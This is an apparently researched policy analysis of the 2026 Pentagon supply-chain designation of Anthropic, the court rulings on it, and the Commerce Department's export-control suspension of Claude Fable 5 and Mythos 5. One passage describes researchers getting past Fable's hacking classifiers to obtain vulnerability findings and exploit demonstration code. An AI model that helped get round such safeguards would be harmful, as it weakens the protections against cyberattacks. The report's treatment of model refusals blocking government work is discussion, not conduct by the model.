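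A usage restriction gives the supplier a say in borderline cases, such as whether a program that ranks targets for an officer to approve in a few seconds counts as an autonomous weapon. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic offered this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as asking a vendor for permission during a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

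The last premise is that the military must be able to depend on its equipment. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that suppliers create operational uncertainty when they reserve control over lawful military uses, even if they have no wish to sabotage anything. This worry is more serious for AI than for a rifle or a truck, because developers train refusals into a model by example and nobody can list in advance every request that will trigger one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, because the agency was using the commercial model and not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

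Even so, the worry is hard to limit to Anthropic. Its competitors also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An all-lawful-uses term stops a supplier from objecting to a use, but it does not guarantee that the model will perform.

### The case for a supplier's limits

Anthropic's first premise is that a supplier may decline to sell. Nobody in the dispute denied this outright. Hegseth said he had other vendors, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose whichever vendor it liked. They disagreed about what else the government could do after it stopped buying from Anthropic, and in particular whether it could stop other companies from doing so.

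Amodei's second premise was that the law lags behind the technology. American surveillance law mostly regulates how the government collects information, for example by tapping phones or searching homes. But agencies can buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. This used to matter less because no agency had enough staff to read everything and assemble it into a profile of each person. A capable model can do that work at little cost, which makes this lawful but once impractical profiling easy. Amodei also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

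A critic can accept all of this and still object that the remedy is a new law. If a company's terms fill the gap, executives whom voters cannot remove are making surveillance policy for the whole country. That is a serious objection, but a term allowing all lawful uses fills the same gap in favour of the executive branch, and Congress has not decided the question in either case. Anthropic's position is easier to defend while the government has other suppliers, because if every frontier lab adopted the same two bans, private companies would in effect be making law.

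The third premise, about weapons, is more technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. A developer knows a good deal about this, but the Pentagon ran its own tests and has more experience of combat. The argument also weakens as models become more reliable. The case against autonomous weapons will then have to rest on moral or legal grounds, while the case against mass surveillance will grow stronger because better models will be more effective at surveillance.

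### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

A finding of supply-chain risk lets a US agency exclude a supplier from government systems and contract work. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under the second go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Differences between the two laws' similar definitions decided the cases.

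| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who poses the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise *subvert* a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise *manipulate* a product |
| **To what effect** | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise *degrade* how the system works | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise *manipulate* how the product works |
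| **What it protects** | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that agencies and their contractors use |
| **Outcome for Anthropic** | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2-1 on 25 September |

Congress passed the law behind section 3252 in 2010, when it feared that a global electronics industry would leave military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". At a hearing in March, a government lawyer argued that trust had broken down so badly that Anthropic might use future software updates to interfere with operations, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Judge Lin wondered why someone who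 questioned the Pentagon would be suspected of planning "a kill switch".

By August the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin found that enforcing a contract openly and in good faith did not make a company an adversary intent on sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, that his decision was arbitrary, and that the statute did not allow him to ban contractors from all commerce with Anthropic. She issued a permanent injunction.

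In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit interpreted the broad wording of section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion, which used the plain dictionary meaning of "manipulate". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive.

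Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, it arranges how the product works and declines to allow some functions. He added that this was more than a risk, since Anthropic was certain to do it. He accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", but wrote that the statute depends on what Anthropic does and "not why Anthropic does it". He did not dispute Lin's conclusion about the other law, because "adversary" and "subvert" do imply hostility.

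The majority had to address evidence that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government had dropped its claim about control after deployment. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply later versions. A refusal learned in training stays in the weights wherever the model runs, so the majority described the technology more accurately on this point. It had less evidence that the two disputed restrictions were in Claude Gov's weights at all. Lin had found them only in the contract. Katsas cited Claude's refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved.

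Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only acts of the same kind, meaning subversive or deceptive manipulation. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) quotes her comparing the majority's sense of "manipulate" to turning a doorknob. She was also concerned that any contractor with restrictions the Pentagon disliked would have to accept its demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

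Henderson seems to me to have the better reading of the sentence.

If "manipulate" already covers every way of arranging a product, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add nothing to the definition. Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" a function, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" a program. In the majority's defence, Congress chose "any person" in 2018 even though the earlier law used "an adversary".

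### One supplier under both statutes

Suppose an American company sells the Army a program that tracks vehicles in drone video. The company's engineers built it not to match faces, and the contract and manual mention this. The Army later asks for face matching, the company refuses, and the secretary considers excluding the company.

Section 3252 requires the secretary to identify an adversary. A domestic company that openly declines one request does not obviously qualify, and it has not subverted anything, because the program does exactly what the manual describes. The designation would fail on Lin's reading, and the D.C. Circuit gave no sign of disagreeing with her.

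The majority's reading of section 4713 covers the company. The company is "any person", its engineers arranged the product to block a function, which is manipulation, and the program does not perform that function, which is denial. The secretary must still find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The company's best defence is that the Army could keep the vehicle tracker and buy face matching elsewhere. The same defence did not help Anthropic, because the judges accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude. The company might do better if face matching were a minor convenience and not part of a critical system. The case would end much earlier on Henderson's reading, because the company deceived nobody.

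Small changes to the facts make the majority's test harder to apply. If the company had secretly programmed the software to misidentify people, even Henderson would allow exclusion. If it had never built face matching, it is unclear whether the omission would count as manipulating the product. If the software could match faces but the licence forbade it, the company would resemble Anthropic as Lin described it, with a contractual limit and no technical one. Katsas relied on Anthropic being "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, so his reasoning might not cover a licence term alone.

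### Whether the Pentagon punished speech

Both courts also had to decide whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove this, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The D.C. Circuit accepted the first two points and rejected the third.

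Katsas relied on the order of events, and Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his account at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, but the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only after he refused the contract term. Hegseth's complaints about "sanctimonious rhetoric" did not change the judges' view that the dispute was contractual.

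Lin reached the opposite conclusion. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger. Michael's 2 March memo justifying the designation lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the penalty. The D.C. Circuit thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough when the government had to act quickly.

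The two judgments conflict less than they appear to because they covered different acts. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from all defence contractors, neither of which was needed to replace a supplier. The timeline explains well why the Pentagon ended the relationship but not why officials went so much further, and Lin's evidence is stronger on that question.

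Refusing a contract term may not be speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that a refusal can rest on principle, and come with statements of principle, without itself being expression. The essay makes an exception for a company that the government forces to create new expression, and Özden thinks Anthropic should have made that argument. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* describes a brief, filed by the libertarian think tank and several civil liberties groups, that treats a model's design as protected expression. If a court accepted that, the Constitution would protect Anthropic's training choices even without a public campaign. Henderson did not reach the First Amendment question because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

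### The rehearing petition and the cost of refusing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit (en banc). Its petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the required notice and chance to respond, and that the judges overlooked direct evidence of retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the first argument with what members of Congress said when they passed the law. On 18 November the government opposed the petition, telling the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

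The full court had not announced a decision by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most petitions of this kind. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

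Until then, both rulings stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other business. The line is hard to draw. The procurement rule bars Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review asks whether that covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports a defence project only indirectly. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe, which would bring back part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

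Anthropic has been able to afford the cost. It told the D.C. Circuit in March that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company. By the time they ruled in September, Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion. In November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, although RedState reports that the company had allowed it.

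A start-up that sells mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its customers because of the same designation before any court ruled, so the threat alone would probably make it accept the Pentagon's terms.

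## When access to a model counts as an export

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what a government customer could do with Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and decided whether anybody could use two of Anthropic's models. It relied on export control law, which requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. Officials designed these controls for things that one party hands to another, such as machine tools, blueprints and program files. A hosted model's customer receives only answers, so the legality of the order depended on whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model.

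### Items, licences and foreign persons

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Part 734* of its Export Administration Regulations sets out what the rules cover. An item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The rules apply to nearly everything in the United States and to American-made items anywhere. They exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results people ordinarily publish and share.

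An item that falls under the rules needs a licence only when a further rule applies to the item, its destination, its recipient or its intended use. The best known of these further rules is the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items, each with its own code. A company that needs a licence applies to the bureau, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

The regulations use "export" in two senses. The ordinary sense is sending an item out of the United States by any means, including electronically. The second, called a deemed export, is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

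If a chip designer in California shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian colleague on a temporary visa, US export rules treat this as an export to India, even if the blueprint never leaves the building. According to *Deemed exports*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule does not apply to permanent residents, so showing the blueprint to a colleague with a green card would not count as an export.

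The bureau usually changes these duties by publishing a regulation. It can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The duty begins when the letter arrives and doesn't bind the company's competitors, who may never hear of it. The bureau has used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, where a public rule would have given buyers months to stock up. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licences do. This makes them fast, but it also means few people can catch a mistake before a letter goes out.

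### The nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly all human specialists. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got past them would probably reach only harmless material.

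Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud supplier, found a way round these safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account, says they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce.

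Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement had no end date. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, adds that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, and left its older models running.

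Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos. He exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but did not mention Fable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counts more than 100 American institutions among the partners, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

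An analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists the conditions for the return that Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to: it would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts more routine coding work. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and a share of its computing power for government testing.

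According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of talks ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The licence requirement was temporary, and officials used it to obtain commitments about models that did not yet exist. Under the definition of an instrument of the state, those commitments matter more than the shutdown because they give the government a continuing role in deciding who gets access.

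### Whether the workaround justified the order

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. The fullest public defence came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the workaround, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

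Reports from the time add a second possible reason, concerning China. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. According to another report, a China-linked group gained access to the model. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that that account rested on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

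Anthropic answered that the workaround was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the workaround as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

Anthropic later ran the examples in Amazon's report through other models. Its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. A foreign intelligence service that lost access to Fable on 12 June therefore lost no ability shown in the report. Anthropic has the most to lose, though, and its test covered only what Amazon's researchers extracted. A patient attacker might have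 developed the technique further and gained abilities that the weaker models don't have. However, Anthropic says that government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

More than 100 security specialists took Anthropic's side in an open letter on 14 June. AI Village, a community of researchers who test AI systems for weaknesses, helped write it. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* argues that determined attackers can get round the safeguards of any language model, so a rule requiring perfect resistance would ban all of them. It adds that reading code for flaws is ordinary defensive work. Attackers now exploit newly reported flaws faster than they used to, and many of the volunteers who repair widely used software are not American.

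Other observers thought Anthropic had invited the order, because the company had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who remarked that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

Hoefer separates two standards the government might have applied. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under a capability standard, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability has become. The capability standard is easier to administer, and there is a serious argument for it, since nobody can recall a capability after it has spread and proof of danger may come too late. But it would also have covered GPT-5.5, and Rozenshtein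 notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. An incremental standard could explain the difference in treatment only if Fable's stronger underlying model made any gap in its safeguards more dangerous. That is plausible, but officials did not show it publicly.

Some people suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. But officials dropped the controls in under three weeks, once Anthropic had changed a classifier and made some promises, which makes revenge a less likely explanation. A government that wanted to punish the company could have kept the controls for much longer.

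### The two legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation, section 744.22(b), which lets the bureau require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

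The regulation seems far too narrow to justify an order covering every foreigner, including a dentist in Toronto with no ties to Russian intelligence. The government's best reply is that the regulation also covers the risk of diversion. An intelligence officer can pose as a dentist online, and Anthropic had no means of telling them apart. That reply would support strict checks on who is using the model, but it would support a worldwide ban only if no check would work. Lutnick also did not explain which military intelligence use he feared.

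The statute has no list of countries, so it suits a worldwide order better, but it requires a procedure. According to the text on LegalFix, a legal reference site, the secretary may impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", on technology identified under the section's first part. That part, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, calls for a regular process involving the Defense, Energy and State departments and other agencies. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed that process, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Kessler testified a month later that the order had gone through no interagency review and had needed none. If he meant that no such process had ever identified models like Fable, the order's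 basis in this statute is weak, because the power to tell a company by letter that it needs a license depends on that identification.

Keeping an earlier rule might have spared Commerce some of this difficulty, but that rule would have covered only model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. It put the weights of the largest unpublished models on the control list and capped chip exports country by country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it. Part 734 still contained a paragraph on AI model weights in April 2026. Thirteen months after giving up the published control, the government imposed a private one on two such models.

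### Whether an answer releases the model

If weights are technology, sending a copy abroad is an export. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for the law because they are the technology itself. Hosted access is harder to classify because only the customer's prompt and the model's reply travel. If the customer is abroad, the answer depends on whether anything controlled has left the United States. If a foreign customer is inside the country, it depends on whether Anthropic has "released" technology, which the regulations define as letting a person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or exchanging the technology in speech or writing.

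The Bureau of Industry and Security had addressed a similar question in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which explains that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. It adds that the regulations do not control services as such, with a few exceptions for matters like missiles and chemical weapons. A user of Fable learns nothing about how Anthropic built it.

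The bureau's treatment of cloud computing supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside the rules as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. The cloud industry has relied on these opinions. But the regulations warn companies not to treat advisory opinions as rulings on whether an item is subject to control, so Commerce has some room to change its position. It would still have to explain the change, which would be hard to do properly in a secret letter to one company.

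Congress appears to have shared the older view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the bureau already had that power. However, courts give unfinished bills little weight, because legislators sometimes vote to clarify powers they believe an agency already has.

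*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, draws another comparison, with software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a machine translates it into the object code that computers run. The deemed export rule covers source code "but not object code", so an American company may give the finished program to a foreign colleague in the next office, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct much of the source code from it. The essay concludes that if the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of copying a model through its answers should not make access to the model a release either.

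The comparison helps foreigners in the United States more than foreigners abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export in the ordinary sense. A user in Canada must rely instead on the simpler argument that no part of the model crosses the border.

The essay also mentions the exception for published software, which seems a weaker defence for Anthropic. In 2016 the bureau defined published items as those the public can obtain without restrictions on sharing them further, and Anthropic has never let the public obtain Fable itself. If it used both defences, the company would also be arguing that customers receive enough of the model for it to count as published, but too little for their access to count as an export.

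One argument for the government does not depend on these definitions. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless observes that export law has always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability the system exists to govern. On this reading, it is prudent to stop the possible export first and argue about the technical facts afterwards. This is a fair account of the law's purpose, but it does not show that an export occurred, and a court would begin with the text of the law.

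### Distillation and controlled answers

The government's strongest reason for treating access as a transfer is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A lab that wants to copy a model's skill sends that model (the "teacher") a large set of questions and stores the replies. It then trains its own model (the "student") on those replies instead of ordinary text. After enough examples, the student solves similar problems in a similar way.

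A student model trained on a teacher model's answers has different weights from the teacher's, and may have far fewer of them. It learns only what the questions cover. Distillation still saves money, because the teacher's developer has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models in this way, so it would be hard for the company to dismiss the danger as imaginary.

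Commerce could argue that a foreign lab has in effect received a model if it can distil it, meaning rebuild the model's skill from its answers. But most users never distil anything, so they have only the kind of potential access that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 is not a release. The argument is stronger against a user who does distil, because a huge and very valuable collection of answers has then crossed the border. The legal question is then whether answers can themselves be controlled technology.

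Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers can count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they control certain equipment and software for cyberattacks. A reply that tells a foreign user how to make such a tool work might qualify. This theory avoids the dispute over release, because the user clearly receives the answer. It would also sensibly cover a working method of attack from Fable but not a recipe or a translation.

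The theory does not fit Lutnick's order, which named the two models but no category of answers and no controlled item that their answers would help to build. A ban on all access would have to be justified as a precaution against dangerous answers that Fable had not yet given, which brings back the problem of potential access. That justification would also depend on how well Anthropic's classifiers worked, which the two sides disputed. The theory would better support a narrower rule, under which a developer that lets a controlled answer through to a foreign user has made an unlicensed export.

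Mayer Brown notes that Commerce could instead publish a temporary entry on the control list, in a holding category for new technologies, and state the technical level at which a model qualifies. All developers would then face the same rule. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers economic sanctions, which the Treasury runs under a different statute and which already bar certain cloud services to Russia. But that statute protects the free exchange of ideas by forbidding controls on "informational materials", which might well include a chatbot's replies.

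### An employee, a customer and an imitator

A Canadian researcher who works at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa might load Fable's weights to test a new classifier. The weights are probably technology, and she is a foreign person with full access to them, so Anthropic would be making a deemed export to Canada. Before 12 June this would have had no consequences, because the government was not enforcing any rule that required a licence for weights. The letter created that requirement with immediate effect. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos but not for Fable, so she was formally allowed to work on only one of the models, although both have the same underlying weights. A colleague with a green card could have worked on both throughout. The law is clearest in this case, but the policy is perhaps at its worst, because the order sidelined some of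 the people who could fix the flaw.

Suppose a paralegal in Canada asks Fable, which her American employer pays for, to summarise a contract. She receives the summary but no weights or source code, and nothing in the summary would help anyone build a controlled item. On the bureau's earlier reasoning, Anthropic has sold a service and exported nothing, yet the letter required a licence. If she asked how to break into a bank's network and the classifiers failed, the reply might count as controlled technology under Rozenshtein's theory, but the contract summary would not.

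The hardest case is a Chinese lab that opens thousands of accounts under false names and sends ten million coding questions. No single reply reveals the weights, and few would qualify as controlled technology, because most concern ordinary programming. But ordinary programming skill is much of what makes a model good at hacking, so judging each answer separately would miss most of what the lab gained. A letter aimed at this lab would suit section 744.22 much better than a worldwide ban did, provided that officials could connect the lab to Chinese military intelligence. They would still need an export to which the licence requirement could apply, and the Remote Access Security Act would supply one. In the meantime, Anthropic can close any of the accounts it finds.

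The order was therefore easiest to justify for a small number of employees and hardest to justify for ordinary customers, who made up nearly all the people it affected.

### Legion's lawsuit and the bureau's new threat

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, while Anthropic was negotiating. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

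The government withdrew the controls a week later, well within the 60 days it normally has to answer a complaint. A court usually dismisses a case as moot once the disputed order is withdrawn, but it can continue if the government is likely to issue a similar order that would also end too soon for a ruling. Legion has a reasonable argument for this exception, since the June order lasted only eighteen days. But the withdrawal made a judgment on the merits much less likely, and whether access is an export is still unsettled.

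Leaving the question open suits the bureau. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily, and Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat works without the bureau sending a second letter. The review under President Trump's June executive order is voluntary, but a lab deciding whether to join now has to consider what happened to Anthropic. Even a company with a strong legal case may give way, because it could lose weeks of sales before a judge reads its complaint.

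The Atlantic Council analysis proposes that Congress require officials to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before they suspend a model already on sale. Officials would have to notify congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless they produced new evidence. The time limit would have made no difference in June, but the written finding might have, because officials would have had to explain why the flaw made Fable more dangerous than the other models that could do the same work.

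### Allied governments and sovereign AI

The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model at the same moment as Russian ones. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it cartoonish that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from the best American models. While Lutnick was travelling to France with Trump for the G7 summit, citizens of the other member countries, all American allies, were still shut out.

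Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered when the two models became unavailable. Lutnick allowed Mythos to return only for American institutions, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access for Project Glasswing's international members. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. An allied bank or power company that used Mythos to find flaws in its own systems had to wait for the Commerce Department to decide. It had no contract with the department and no right to appeal the decision.

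Such episodes strengthen the argument for "sovereign AI", a government's ability to run capable models without another government's consent. Projects described this way vary widely in value. Many countries want data centres on their own soil. These protect a state's records from foreign access, but they would not have helped in June, because American technology stays under American export rules wherever it is. A copy of Fable's weights in a Paris data centre would more clearly need the bureau's permission than a prompt sent from Paris to California would.

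To protect itself from such an order, a government needs a model that the United States has no legal power to withdraw. It could pay for its own, but investors' spending on the American labs suggests that staying at the frontier would cost more than most governments could justify. It could use an open-weight model, which may lag behind the best hosted ones. Or it could turn to a Chinese supplier, an option Anthropic unintentionally advertised through its tests with Kimi K2.7, but it would then depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

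Most allies will probably keep buying American models and hold a weaker alternative in reserve. A nineteen-day interruption is expensive for a company that relies on one supplier, but it costs much less than building a national frontier lab. That calculation would change if the Commerce Department used the power again, particularly for a reason unrelated to security, such as a trade dispute.

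## Voluntary review and de facto licensing

While Anthropic negotiated to get Fable back on sale in June 2026, officials were deciding how to check other labs' models before release. The White House calls these checks voluntary, but critics with quite different politics from one another call them de facto licensing, meaning that developers need government approval to release a model even though no law requires it.

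An ordinary licensing system has four features. People need an authority's permission before they act, the authority decides by stated criteria, acting without permission has consequences, and a rejected applicant can appeal. For example, an American drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The law requires evidence that the medicine is safe and effective, selling it without approval is an offence, and a company whose application is rejected can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

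### Limits the labs set themselves

Labs restricted access to some of their models before the government asked them to. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model only to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government, through Project Glasswing. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), a legal briefing, Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Glasswing members needed Anthropic's permission, which Anthropic could require because sellers may choose their customers.

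Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI postponed Astra 6.1 because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. A company can reverse such a decision at any time, and a rival with lower standards does not have to follow it.

Under agreements dating from 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. The centre can tell a company what it found, but the company decides what to do about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the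 results.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that voluntary review is enough. Labs could agree to give testers any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. That works as long as every lab takes part and acts on what the testers find, but a lab that disagreed with them could release its model anyway.

### Section 3 of the June order

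President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had declined to sign a nearly identical draft because he thought it was too regulatory, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The main change cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

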